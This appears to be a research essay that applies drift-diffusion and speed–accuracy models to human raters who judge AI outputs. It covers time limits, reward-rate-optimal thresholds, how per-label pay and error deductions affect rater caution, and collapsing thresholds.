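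*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes a way to estimate a threshold without known answers or repeats. The method relies on the fastest responses, because a high threshold makes very quick decisions rare at almost any drift rate. It assumes that all raters share one threshold, so it can't compare the caution of individual raters in a mixed pool. Fast guesses would also make the estimated threshold too low.

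The answers should also be of similar length, because EZ-diffusion relies on the variance of response times and longer answers take longer to read. Suppose a rater has a drift rate and threshold of 1, with time measured in units of five minutes. Half the pairs are short and require two minutes of non-decision time, and half are long and require eight. If the company analyses them all together, it will underestimate the drift rate by 16% and overestimate the threshold by 20%. A single half-hour interruption during one of a hundred judgments has about the same effect (both calculated from the formulas), so the company would need to record when raters leave the page. Even then, fits developed for one-second choices may not carry over to tasks that last several minutes.

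### Existing models of annotators

Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fitted a sequential-sampling model to people's judgments of AI answers and estimated each person's ability and caution separately. The closest studies either leave out response times or use them for another purpose.

Some recent models describe raters in detail using only their labels. *BayesJudge* (2026) represents each human rater by a table of probabilities for recording A, B or a tie, depending on the underlying verdict. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates how severely each rater scores text summaries, after allowing for their quality. Severity is different from caution, since a rater can give low scores after barely reading the text. Neither approach can show whether a rater's mistakes come from stopping too early.

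*ResponseRank* (2025) uses the drift-diffusion model to simulate raters. It sets the drift rate to the difference in value between two options, then uses the simulated choices and response times to test a method for training reward models. The results show how the method would perform if raters behaved as the model predicts. Fitting the model to data from real raters would test that assumption.

Other projects collect data that would be useful for such a fit. *Beyond Labels* (2026) modeled how long crowd workers took to select or rank words, with 25 questions of each type per person. It excluded anyone who got a known-answer question wrong, which is a reasonable way to remove inattentive workers but also removes the errors needed to estimate ability and caution. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers. It suggests flagging unusually fast reading as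 possibly low in quality and repeated rereading as a sign of low confidence. In the drift-diffusion model, a fast reader may instead have a high drift rate, and someone who rereads may have a high threshold.

*Much Ado About Time* (2016) shows how little response time reveals when researchers compare people without separating ability from caution. Crowd workers answered questions about what appeared in videos. Those who spent longer found slightly more of what was there (correlation 0.23), but their positive answers were hardly more reliable (0.04). The researchers considered the trend too slight to act on. But careful workers and struggling workers can both be slow, so the correlation across workers could be weak even if an individual worker would benefit greatly from taking more time.

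One obstacle is that researchers rarely get raters' response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that standard preference datasets don't yet include them. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), annotation platforms typically record how long each decision takes and could release those times.

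## How accuracy grows with time when the stopping moment is imposed

Even with complete records of response times, a company would know only how accurate its raters were when they chose to stop. To learn how accurate they would have been with half or twice the time, the company would have to control when they answer.

### Instructions, deadlines and signals

The easiest way to change people's pace is to ask them to be quicker or more careful. But Heitz notes that people interpret the request differently, tend to drift back to their natural pace, and struggle to distinguish more than three levels of urgency.

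Heitz and Engle gave people between 200 and 700 milliseconds to identify the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH, in which the outer letters suggest the wrong answer. People with high and low working memory scores both performed at chance when they answered very quickly, and were about equally accurate when they had enough time. Between these extremes, the high scorers' accuracy rose faster with time. An experiment with a single deadline could have found a large difference between the groups or none, depending on the deadline.

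But because people can prepare for a deadline, the difference in accuracy between 200 and 700 milliseconds may reflect a change in caution as well as the extra time.

The signal-to-respond procedure avoids this problem by having people answer when they get a signal, usually a tone, at a random moment. In Reed's 1973 experiment, the signal was the disappearance of the display. Because the timing is random, differences in accuracy between early and late signals reflect the time available, and plotting accuracy against that time gives the speed–accuracy function. In 1977 Wayne Wickelgren argued for measuring this whole curve instead of a single average time and accuracy score.

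The procedure also has weaknesses. Someone who has already decided may wait for a late signal, and watching for the signal takes attention. Meyer and colleagues reduced the first problem by letting people answer whenever they were ready and interrupting them with a signal only on some trials. Dambacher and Hübner compared deadlines with signals, using the same people and task. The two methods gave surprisingly similar results, although accuracy tended to be lower with signals.

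### A curve with three parameters

Studies of this kind often measure accuracy by d-prime, written $d'$, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from a general tendency to say yes:

$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

For a verifier, a hit would be accepting a correct output and a false alarm would be accepting a faulty one. The function $z$ converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A verifier who accepts 84% of correct outputs and 16% of faulty ones has a $d'$ of about 2, and so does one who accepts 98% of correct outputs and 50% of faulty ones. The second verifier distinguishes good outputs from bad equally well but accepts too readily. For a person with no bias toward accepting or rejecting, $d'$ values of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to 69%, 84% and 93% correct, and a $d'$ of 0 corresponds to chance.

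Researchers usually describe the growth of $d'$ with this curve:

$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1-e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \quad\text{for } t>\delta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ before that}$$

The starting point, $\delta$, is the time at which accuracy first rises above chance. The asymptote, $\lambda$, is the level that accuracy approaches as the person gets more time. The rate, $\beta$, determines how quickly accuracy approaches that level. Accuracy covers 63% of the distance from chance to the asymptote in the first $1/\beta$ seconds after the starting point, and 63% of what remains in the next $1/\beta$ seconds.

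Two conditions can differ in any one of these parameters. Heitz and Engle's groups differed only in rate. If two groups differed only in asymptote, the one with the lower asymptote would never catch up, however much time it had.

### Judging whether a sentence makes sense

Brian McElree and colleagues used the signal-to-respond procedure in 2003 to study how readers connect a verb with a subject several words earlier. In *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism* (2015), Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke repeated one of those experiments with spoken sentences. Five Yale undergraduates heard sentences such as "The book ripped", "The book that the editor admired ripped" and "The book that the editor who quit the journal admired ripped". In other versions the last word was "laughed", which makes no sense for a book. The students judged 384 sentences over four sessions.

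Johns and colleagues used a variant that collects many answers per sentence. Fifteen tones sounded at intervals of 350 milliseconds, starting just before the final word, and the students responded at every tone. They pressed both keys while undecided, then "yes" or "no" once they had decided, and could change their answer at later tones. They knew when each tone would come but could not choose when to answer.

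The asymptotes were 3.90 for the shortest sentences, 2.69 for the middle ones and 1.49 for the longest. A single rate of 0.83 per second fitted all three. Accuracy rose above chance after 0.83 seconds for the shortest sentences and after 1.22 seconds for both longer kinds. The table converts the fitted curves into percentages correct, calculated for a listener who does not lean towards either answer:

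| Words between subject and verb | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Four | 74% | 85% | 89% | 91% |
| Eight | 64% | 72% | 75% | 77% |

After two seconds, the students were already more accurate on the shortest sentences than they ever became on the longest. The added words made them less likely to recover the right noun at all. Having to recover it caused a delay, but the delay wasn't longer for eight words than for four. Johns and colleagues conclude, as McElree's team did, that people go straight to the noun in memory instead of searching back through the sentence. The evidence for the delay is less consistent, since one of the five students started slightly earlier on the longer sentences.

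The researchers then tested 22 people aged 16 to 24 from the local community, whose reading ability varied widely. Those with larger vocabularies, the study's measure of reading ability, had clearly higher final accuracy, and extra time would not have removed the difference. Johns and colleagues found no link between vocabulary and either rate or starting point, but with 22 people they could have missed a modest one. The group as a whole also started later than the students, at 1.27 seconds for the shortest sentences.

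Other sentences do affect speed. Martin and McElree (2018), in *Retrieval cues and syntactic ambiguity resolution*, tested 15 people on sentences such as "The actress sent the jewelry frowned". Readers tend to assume that the actress did the sending and have to start again at "frowned". In a clearer version, "The actress who was sent the jewelry frowned", accuracy took about 0.74 seconds from the starting point to cover 63% of the distance to its asymptote. It took about a quarter of a second longer in the ambiguous version.

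The verb affected the asymptote instead. Jewelry can sparkle but can't frown, so "frowned" points more clearly to the actress. For the ambiguous sentences, the asymptote was 3.05 with verbs like "frowned" and 2.59 with verbs like "sparkled".

Distance can also slow people down without making them less accurate. Dillon, Chow and colleagues (2014), in *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, studied the Mandarin word *ziji* ("self"), which can refer to someone in the same clause or an earlier one. Their 17 participants eventually accepted the two kinds of sentence about equally often (83% for the same clause and 87% for the earlier one), but they took longer to get there when the word referred to the earlier clause. The researchers suggest that people look in the nearest clause first. The difference in speed was small, and it was unclear whether accuracy rose at a slower rate or started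 rising later.

### What the diffusion model predicts

The exponential curve describes how accuracy grows but doesn't explain why. The drift-diffusion model gives a prediction if we assume that the person keeps gathering evidence until the signal and then chooses whichever answer is ahead. Moehlis, Brown and colleagues, in *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*, call this the interrogation protocol. With the noise $s$ set to 1, the net evidence at time $t$ has an average of $vt$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$. If the drift rate is positive, the person is right whenever the evidence is above zero, which has probability

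$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{vt}{\sqrt{t}}\right) = \Phi(v\sqrt{t})$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The formula leaves out non-decision time, which would shift the curve to the right, just as the starting point $\delta$ does.

Imposing a time is less efficient than letting people stop when they have enough evidence. With a drift rate and threshold of 1, a person who decides when to stop is right 88.1% of the time and takes 0.76 units on average. If a signal always stops them at 0.76 units, they are right only 80.8% of the time, and they would need 1.39 units per item to reach 88.1% (calculated from the two formulas). People who choose when to stop can finish clear cases early and spend longer on cases where the evidence is mixed. Moehlis and colleagues note that if an inspector has to fix the sample size in advance, the best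 procedure is an older test by Neyman and Pearson, not Wald's.

According to this formula, accuracy always rises towards 100%, which doesn't match the asymptotes in the sentence experiments. The formula assumes that every item has the same drift rate. The full drift-diffusion model, as *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* describes it, lets the drift rate vary between items. Suppose that it follows a normal distribution with mean $v$ and standard deviation $\eta$. At time $t$, differences between items contribute $\eta^2t^2$ to the variance of the evidence and noise contributes $t$. Dividing the average by the new standard deviation gives

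$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{vt}{\sqrt{\eta^2t^2+t}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v}{\sqrt{\eta^2+1/t}}\right)$$

As $t$ grows, $1/t$ disappears and accuracy levels off at $\Phi(v/\eta)$. The table shows both predictions for an average drift rate of 1 (calculated from the formulas):

| Time allowed | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 9 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same drift rate for every item ($\eta = 0$) | 69% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% | 100% |
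| Drift rate varies ($\eta = 1$) | 67% | 76% | 81% | 83% | 84% |

The limit of 84% is the share of items with a positive drift rate. On the other 16%, the evidence as this person understands it points to the wrong answer, so more time makes an error more likely. With a drift rate of −0.5, the person is right 31% of the time after one unit of time and 16% after four. For example, a rater who doesn't know that a cited study is invented might find the answer more convincing the more carefully they read it.

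The model may also explain why conditions can differ in only one parameter. The asymptote in $d'$ is $2v/\eta$, and accuracy reaches 63% of it in about $0.67/\eta^2$ units of time. Doubling the average drift rate $v$ doubles the asymptote without changing that time. Halving the noise has the same effect as doubling both $v$ and $\eta$, so accuracy reaches 63% of the same asymptote in a quarter of the time.

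However, the two curves have different shapes. If both reach 63% of the asymptote after 0.67 units, the exponential curve reaches 95% after 2 units and the diffusion curve after about 9. Fitting an exponential curve to short delays could therefore make accuracy seem closer to its asymptote than it is.

Accuracy may also level off for other reasons, so a flat curve alone doesn't show that someone has reached the limit of their knowledge. If old evidence leaks away as new evidence arrives, the total stops growing. Under the formulas from Moehlis and colleagues, a person with a drift rate of 1 who loses evidence at a rate of 1 per unit of time never exceeds 92% accuracy. A person who silently decides at a threshold of 1 and then waits for the signal never exceeds 88.1%, however late it comes. This second limit depends on how cautious the person is, and they could exceed it by continuing to weigh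 the evidence.

### Time limits for raters

If these curves apply to raters, the value of an extra minute depends on how much time they already have. If one unit of time is five minutes and the drift rate varies as in the second row of the table, raising the limit from 75 seconds to five minutes would increase accuracy by about nine percentage points. Raising it from five minutes to twenty would add about five, and removing the limit would add less than three more.

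On the steep part of the curve, a company could improve accuracy by giving raters more time. Near the asymptote, more knowledge would help more than extra time, so the company could, for instance, provide reference material or assign the item to someone who knows the subject. A rater who uses extra time to look up a claim also gets new evidence, which may raise the asymptote.

A company could find out where its raters are on the curve by showing them pairs with known answers, clearing the screen at unpredictable moments and asking for an immediate choice. Heitz notes that three time limits are enough to describe a curve mathematically, and that experimenters often use five to eight. The main obstacle is the number of judgments required. At 76% accuracy, estimating one point with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 73 judgments. Six points would take 438 judgments, or more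 than 36 hours at an average of five minutes each.

The company could spread this work over many raters, but their average curve may not describe any of them. If half reached their asymptote within two minutes and the other half made no progress until the fifth minute, the average would show a gradual improvement that no individual made. Johns and colleagues fitted each person's data separately, partly to avoid this kind of distortion.

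Long answers may also produce a different curve. In the sentence experiments, people had heard or read everything they needed by the end of the final word. A rater stopped after two minutes may not have started the second answer, and accuracy could stay low until they reach it. A tight limit could then reduce accuracy more than the smooth curve predicts, especially if the fault that decides the rating comes late in the text.

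## The threshold that earns the most and what pay per task does to it

When nobody imposes a time limit, raters set their own thresholds, and the way a company pays them may affect their choice. Suppose a person earns a fixed amount for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A higher threshold makes each answer more likely to earn money, but leaves time for fewer answers. The reward rate combines these two effects. If a correct answer earns 1, it is

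$$\text{reward rate} = \frac{1-P(\text{error})}{\text{mean decision time}+D}$$

where $D$ is all the other time that an item takes, including non-decision time and the wait for the next item. In 2002 Gold and Shadlen proposed that people choose the threshold that maximises this rate.

### Finding the best threshold

It is easier to turn the fraction upside down and look for the threshold that gives the shortest average time per correct answer. With the drift-diffusion formulas for errors and decision time, and the noise $s$ set to 1, that time is

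$$\frac{b}{v}\left(1-e^{-2vb}\right) + D\left(1+e^{-2vb}\right)$$

The first term is the time spent weighing evidence, which grows with the threshold. The second is the overhead. Someone who guesses is right on half the items, so each correct answer costs them $2D$ in overhead. As the threshold rises, errors become rarer and the overhead falls towards $D$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives the best threshold:

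$$e^{2vb}-1 = 2v(vD-b)$$

The left side increases with $b$ and the right side decreases, so only one threshold satisfies the equation. Bogacz and colleagues proved that several other goals also have a single best threshold, including some that give extra weight to accuracy.

With a drift rate of 1 and $D = 2$, the best threshold is about 0.65. The person then gets 21% of items wrong and spends 0.37 units of time on each decision. With $D = 10$, the best threshold is about 1.45, and the person gets 5% wrong and spends 1.30 units of time on each decision (calculated from the formulas).

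Longer gaps between items should therefore make people more careful. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 1.45 produces about 20% more correct answers per item and adds 0.92 units of decision time. When $D$ is 2, each item takes 39% longer, so the person earns less per hour. When $D$ is 10, each item takes only 9% longer, so the person earns more per hour. A rater who is paid only for correct labels therefore has a reason to read each pair more carefully when the annotation platform is slow to load the next one.

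On very hard items, the threshold that earns the most is so low that the person answers almost at random. With $D = 2$ and a drift rate of 0.25, the best threshold is 0.24, and the person is wrong 47% of the time. A company may want its raters to spend longest on difficult pairs, but paying for correct answers can encourage them to spend the least time there. When a queue mixes several kinds of item, time spent on one is time lost for the others. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2014), in *Learning to maximize reward rate*, show that the best threshold for one kind of item in such a queue depends on how well the other kinds pay.

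### How close people come to it

Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested the theory on 80 people, mostly Princeton students. Each correct answer earned one cent, and the highest earner in every group of 20 won an extra $100. Twenty people judged the direction of moving dots in seven-minute blocks. The other 60 judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid, in four-minute blocks. Because blocks had a fixed length, slower people had fewer chances to earn. The gap between a response and the next item was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, depending on the block.

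People were slower and more accurate when the gaps were longer, as the theory predicts, but their thresholds were too high on average. The top-earning 30% took about the optimal time for their error rates under the theory, except in blocks where they made almost no errors. The middle 60% took too long, and some of the lowest earners took about ten times as long as other participants. One person counted the asterisks row by row on hard choices, taking up to 9.1 seconds. Any correct theory would place high earners near the best threshold, so the stronger evidence for the drift-diffusion model is that it predicted where that threshold was.

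In another condition, the gap was half a second, with an extra 1.5 seconds after each error. According to the theory, people should be as careful here as with a constant two-second gap, because only the sum of the two delays affects the best threshold. Participants overall responded differently in the two conditions, but in the asterisk task those who earned more than the median had nearly the same error rates and response times in both.

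Simen and colleagues (2009) collected much more data from each of nine people. In their first experiment, as Khodadadi and colleagues describe it, participants judged moving dots in four-minute blocks, and the gap between items changed from block to block. Thresholds rose with the gap but were again too high on average. Holmes and Cohen (2014) report in *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents* that participants earned 97 to 99% of the maximum on average in related tests where one answer was more likely or better paid than the other.

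People can set the threshold slightly wrong and still earn nearly the maximum. With a drift rate of 1 and $D = 2$, a threshold that is 25% too high reduces earnings by only about 1% (calculated from the formulas). Earnings are therefore a weak test of whether someone has found the best threshold, and people have little financial reason to look for it.

Practice removes much of the excess caution. Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, trained 17 people for 13 to 15 one-hour sessions and paid them two cents per correct answer. The share of dots moving together ranged from zero to 32%. After about five sessions, decision times were close to the best on the three easiest levels, and in the later sessions participants earned about 98% of the maximum on those levels. They remained too slow when 4% of the dots moved together and when none did. When none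 did, the best strategy was to guess at once, but nobody had told participants that some blocks were like this.

Accuracy hardly changed during the training. Thresholds fell, which would normally cause more errors, but drift rates rose enough to compensate. If the same happened with raters, a company would see them get faster with experience but stay as accurate, and might not notice that they had become less cautious.

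Later experiments have produced mixed results. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, review several that found people too cautious, especially on hard items, and one in which long delays after errors made people's usual caution roughly optimal. They distinguish between working for a fixed time and completing a fixed number of items. If only correct labels earned money, a rater with 40 pairs to judge and no other use for their time would earn the most by being extremely careful. Reward rate matters when finishing early lets them start another batch. Taylor and colleagues found that people came at least as close to the highest reward rate with a fixed number of items as with a fixed time.

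All these comparisons depend on the model used to calculate the best threshold. *Of monkeys and men* points out that Bogacz's and Balci's teams assumed the threshold stays constant within each item, so their results don't show how people compare with someone whose threshold changes during an item.

### Why people are too careful

One explanation is that people dislike being wrong even when errors carry no extra penalty. The experiment deducted nothing for errors, but Bogacz and colleagues estimated the penalty that would have made each group's behaviour the most profitable. It was 0.14 cents per error for the top 30% of earners, about half a cent for the middle 60%, and nearly one cent for the bottom 10%. A slightly different formula, which also gave extra weight to accuracy, fitted the slowest group better. Holmes and Cohen suggest that people may arrive expecting mistakes to have bad consequences,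 as they often do outside the laboratory, and learn with practice that in these tasks they lose only the chance of a reward.

Another explanation is that people can't judge the length of the gaps precisely, and so can't tell exactly which threshold is best. In that case it is safer to aim high. With a drift rate of 1 and $D = 2$, a threshold half a unit too low costs 14% of earnings, while one half a unit too high costs 7% (calculated from the formulas). Balci and colleagues gave their participants a separate test of how consistently they could judge when one second had passed. The people with the most variable estimates tended to be furthest from the best decision times. This is better evidence than the estimated penalties, because the researchers calculated those from the same excess caution they were trying to explain.

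Adjusting the threshold may also take effort. Balci's participants seem to have used one threshold for the three easier levels instead of a separate one for each. This reduced their earnings only slightly, and Holmes and Cohen argue that it may even have been the best policy once the effort of adjusting is counted.

### Paying for every label

A company that can't tell which labels are correct may pay for all of them. Suppose it pays $w$ per label and deducts $p$ for each error, and for now suppose it finds every error. The rater then earns

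$$\frac{w-p\,P(\text{error})}{\text{mean decision time}+D}$$

per unit of time. If $p = 0$, each label earns the same whether it is right or wrong, so the most profitable threshold is zero and the rater should guess instantly. If $p = w$, an error earns nothing, and the best threshold is the same as for a person who earns money only for correct answers.

In the basic drift-diffusion model, any deduction for errors, however small, makes some care worthwhile. When the threshold $b$ is close to zero, the decision time is about $b^2$ and the error probability is about $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{vb}{2}$, where $v$ is the drift rate. With a drift rate of 1, a threshold of 0.1 takes about 0.01 units of time and reduces errors from 50% to 45%. Halving the threshold halves the reduction in errors but cuts the time to a quarter. A low enough threshold therefore saves more in deductions than the time is worth.

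But small deductions buy very little accuracy. The table shows the most profitable choice for a rater with a drift rate of 1, when $D = 2$ and each label pays 1 (calculated from the formulas):

| Deduction per error | Best threshold | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 9% |

If the company checks only one label in ten, it has to deduct ten times as much for each error it finds to give the same incentive as checking every label, assuming the rater cares only about average earnings.

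Laboratory studies suggest that people adjust their thresholds in response to penalties. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, larger penalties for errors led to higher thresholds, while larger rewards for correct answers led to lower thresholds and higher drift rates. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, participants earned a bonus based on the coins they collected, and they changed how much evidence they required when errors lost them coins or time.

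### When a guesser can skip the reading

The basic model assumes that $D$ is the same whether someone guesses or weighs the evidence. This is roughly true when the evidence is a display of dots, but a rater who guesses can skip reading the answers, which saves most of the time an item takes.

As an illustration with assumed times and error rates, suppose that each label pays 1 and that opening an item and recording a choice takes 10 seconds. A careful rater also spends 60 seconds reading and 10 seconds deciding, and is wrong 10% of the time. A guesser skips the reading and deciding, and is wrong half the time. With a deduction of 1 per error, the guesser earns 0.050 per second and the careful rater earns 0.011. With a deduction of 1.9, the guesser earns 0.005 and the careful rater earns 0.010. Guessing earns more until the deduction reaches about 1.79.

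Below that level, a slightly larger deduction doesn't make the guesser any more careful. In the basic model, a rater can gain a little accuracy in very little time, but here the rater has to read for a minute before having any evidence to weigh. The rater therefore either guesses or reads the whole text, although a real rater could also read only part of each text.

Longer texts raise the required deduction toward 2, the level at which a guesser earns nothing. If the careful rater took 419 seconds per pair, as the raters in CH-Wang and colleagues' study did, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the required deduction would be 1.96. Deductions this large also penalize honest raters heavily. At 1.9 per error, a careful rater who gets 30% of difficult items wrong loses 57% of their pay for those items. Deductions also can't be applied to pairs with no correct answer.

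Some of the first 20 participants in the asterisk experiment found a similar shortcut. In some blocks they held down one key, which answered each item the moment it appeared and was right about half the time. With a half-second gap, this earned about one cent per second. Someone who looked at the asterisks, took 0.65 seconds to answer and was right 80% of the time would have earned 0.7 cents per second (calculated from the pay and the gap). For the remaining participants, Bogacz and colleagues started each item only after they had released both keys.

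A rating platform could make guessing less profitable by locking the answer buttons for the first 60 seconds of each item. In the example above, a guesser would then spend 70 seconds per item, and the careful rater would earn more once the deduction exceeded about 0.30. The lock would work less well if the guesser could use that minute for something else.

If 90% of AI outputs are acceptable, a verifier who accepts everything without reading is wrong only 10% of the time, as often as the careful rater in the example. Deducting the same amount for every error then can't make careful work more profitable than accepting everything, at least while careful work still earns anything. The company could deduct only for missed faults, but if a careful verifier misses one fault in ten and the times are as above, the deduction has to be almost nine times the pay for one item for careful work to earn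 more. It could instead base the deduction on test outputs, half of them with planted faults, as long as verifiers can't tell which outputs are tests.

### Honesty and continued work

These calculations assume that raters care only about money and time. Many raters probably also want to do honest work, protect their reputation and keep their jobs. The experiments described above didn't study raters, but they show that people often take more care than they are paid to take. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) also found that participants traded speed against accuracy in a way that was close to the best possible, in a task that offered no explicit reward for being right.

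A dislike of errors has the same effect in the formulas as a deduction. In the example with 60 seconds of reading and no deduction, reading becomes the better choice only if a rater feels each error as a loss of about 1.79 times the pay for a label. Bogacz and colleagues estimated smaller penalties, between 0.14 and 0.98 times the pay for a correct answer. But skipping a text one has agreed to read may feel much worse than misjudging asterisks, so the laboratory figures could greatly underestimate how much honesty matters to raters. On the other hand, most of the excess caution in Balci's experiment disappeared with practice, and some raters do the same work for months.

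The prospect of continued work can be a stronger incentive than deductions. Suppose one item in ten has a known answer, and the company dismisses anyone who gets fewer than 16 of the first 20 right. A guesser has a 0.6% chance of passing, compared with 96% for a rater who is right 90% of the time. At 10 seconds per item, the guesser reaches the twentieth known item after about 33 minutes and has been paid for 200 labels. A careful rater needs about four and a half hours to earn as much. Guessing is a poor choice for anyone who expects to work much longer than that and has no equally good work elsewhere, but it may still attract people who can easily open a new account.

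Rewards can make people both faster and more accurate. In *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control*, 39 people had to look at a target and ignore a distractor. When they could win 50 pence, they started their eye movements after 271 milliseconds on average, compared with 281 when they could win nothing, and they looked at the distractor less often. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* (Wolf and Lappe, 2022) found a similar improvement in 36 people who could earn up to ten cents per item. In the drift-diffusion model fitted to their data, reward changed the threshold and increased the drift rate.

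If better pay increased a rater's drift rate from 1 to 1.2 and left the threshold at 1, errors would fall from 11.9% to 8.3% and the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.69. So paying raters more for good work wouldn't necessarily make them slower. However, participants in these eye-movement studies earned the money only by looking at the right target, and earned more for doing so quickly. A flat payment per label doesn't reward accuracy in this way, and a higher drift rate wouldn't help a rater who doesn't read the answers.

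## Thresholds that fall as deliberation goes on

The pay calculations assumed that a rater needs the same amount of evidence at every moment. In practice, a rater who has compared two answers for ten minutes may choose one on weaker evidence than they would have accepted after two minutes. Psychologists call a threshold that falls over time a collapsing threshold. In the drift-diffusion model, the fixed threshold $b$ becomes a function of time, $b(t)$, and the person stops when the net evidence reaches $+b(t)$ or $-b(t)$.

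An urgency signal is a pressure to respond that grows over time. Suppose a person keeps a separate total for each answer and urgency adds the same amount to both. If the threshold is 1 and urgency has grown to 0.3, an answer needs only 0.7 from evidence to be chosen. The person would make the same choice at the same moment without urgency if the threshold had fallen to 0.7. Urgency can also multiply the evidence, and once the multiplier has doubled, half as much evidence is enough. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of random stimuli account for trial-to-trial variability* therefore treats an urgency signal and a collapsing threshold as equivalent in theory.

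A falling threshold and a growing urgency signal are equivalent only if urgency acts on the accumulated total. In the urgency-gating model, urgency instead multiplies an estimate based mainly on the latest evidence, while older evidence fades. For example, a rater might read five minutes of evidence for answer A, then five minutes of equally strong evidence for answer B. A rater who adds up the evidence would end undecided, but an urgency-gating rater would prefer B.

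### What a long wait reveals

A fixed threshold is the best rule when all items are equally difficult and the person knows how difficult they are. Suppose instead that half of a rater's pairs have a drift rate of 1 and half have a drift rate of 0.25, and the rater always stops at a threshold of 1. After two units of time, the rater is still undecided on 4% of the easier pairs and 10% of the harder ones, so about 70% of the undecided pairs are hard. After four units, 86% of the undecided pairs are hard (calculated from the drift-diffusion model). So when a rater has been undecided for a long time, the pair is more likely to be hard, and another minute on a hard pair will probably add little.

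The same net evidence also justifies less confidence as time passes. If drift rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability that A is better, given net evidence $X$ at time $t$, is

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{t+1}}\right)$$

With $X = 1$, this falls from 76% after one unit of time to 67% after four and 62% after nine, because an advantage that builds up slowly is more likely to be noise.

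Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, worked out the best stopping rule by dynamic programming, which finds the best plan by starting at the end and working backwards. Let $g$ be the person's current belief that A is correct, and let a correct choice earn 1. The person can choose A, which earns $g$ on average, choose B, which earns $1-g$, or wait a moment longer at a cost of $c$ per unit of time. The value of the situation is the best of the three:

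$$V(g,t)=\max\{\,g,\;\;1-g,\;\;E[V(g',t+\Delta t)]-c\,\Delta t\,\}$$

Here $g'$ is the belief the person will hold after waiting, and $E$ is the average over what they might learn. The researchers assumed that the person has to choose by some very late time, so $V$ is then the larger of $g$ and $1-g$. From there they calculated $V$ backward to the start in steps of five milliseconds. This gives the confidence at which answering becomes as good as waiting for each moment.

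More time improves a rater's accuracy only if it could change their choice. For example, a rater is 70% sure that A is better than B. If another minute would leave them either 80% or 60% sure, they would choose A in both cases, so that minute by itself gains them nothing. If it would leave them either 95% or 45% sure, they would switch to B in the second case and be right 55% of the time. Their average accuracy would rise from 70% to 75%, so the minute would be worth spending if their time were worth less than 5% of the reward. When difficulty is unknown, later evidence changes the rater's beliefs less and less, so it seldom changes their choice.

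When items vary in difficulty, the confidence required to decide falls towards 50% as deliberation goes on, even if the penalty for waiting stays constant. It falls faster when the items are harder overall, when the next item follows quickly, or when the penalty for waiting grows.

The best rule is the same for every item because it depends only on the person's belief and the time elapsed. But Khodadadi and colleagues show that people should set a separate threshold for each kind of item if something reveals the difficulty in advance. A platform that marked its pairs as easy or hard would therefore remove much of the reason for raters to lower their thresholds as they read.

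### When the gap between the options is unknown

In those calculations, every correct answer receives the same reward. But a rater choosing between two summaries of a report may face a large difference in quality or almost none, and choosing the worse one matters much more when the difference is large. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) compared two versions of a problem in which a chooser receives the value of whichever option they pick and loses a fixed amount for each unit of time spent deciding.

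In the known-gap version, the chooser knows how much better one option is than the other, but not which one is better. The best threshold is constant because, if the evidence is still evenly balanced after a long time, the chooser attributes this to noise and is in the same position as at the start.

In the unknown-gap version, the chooser starts with a separate, uncertain estimate of each option's value. Evenly balanced evidence after a long time then suggests that the options are about equally good, and the chooser should pick one and move on. If the evidence about each option has a noise of 1, the best threshold at late times is approximately

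$$b(t) \approx \frac{1}{2c\,(1/\sigma^2+t)}$$

where $c$ is the cost per unit of time and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the chooser's initial uncertainty about each option's value. Late in a decision, doubling the time spent roughly halves the evidence required. The threshold always approaches zero in the end, but it doesn't have to fall from the beginning. With some costs and levels of uncertainty, it rises first.

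The threshold falls faster when the gap is uncertain than when only the clarity of the evidence is. If the chooser knows the gap but not how clear the evidence will be, the threshold eventually falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, because further evidence becomes less likely to change their mind. If the gap is unknown, the threshold falls in proportion to $1/t$, because a mistake also becomes less likely to matter. *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* (2016) also used dynamic programming to study choices between options of unknown value, and found that the two thresholds should move towards each other over time.

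### Deliberating where it matters least

When raters compare answers by preference, a fixed threshold makes them spend longer on pairs where the choice matters less. Suppose the drift rate equals the difference in value between two answers, and a rater has a threshold of 1. When the difference is 1, the rater takes 0.76 units of time on average, and the chosen answer is worth 0.38 more on average than one picked at random. When the difference is 0.25, the rater takes 0.98 units, which is 29% longer, and gains only 0.03, about a twelfth as much.

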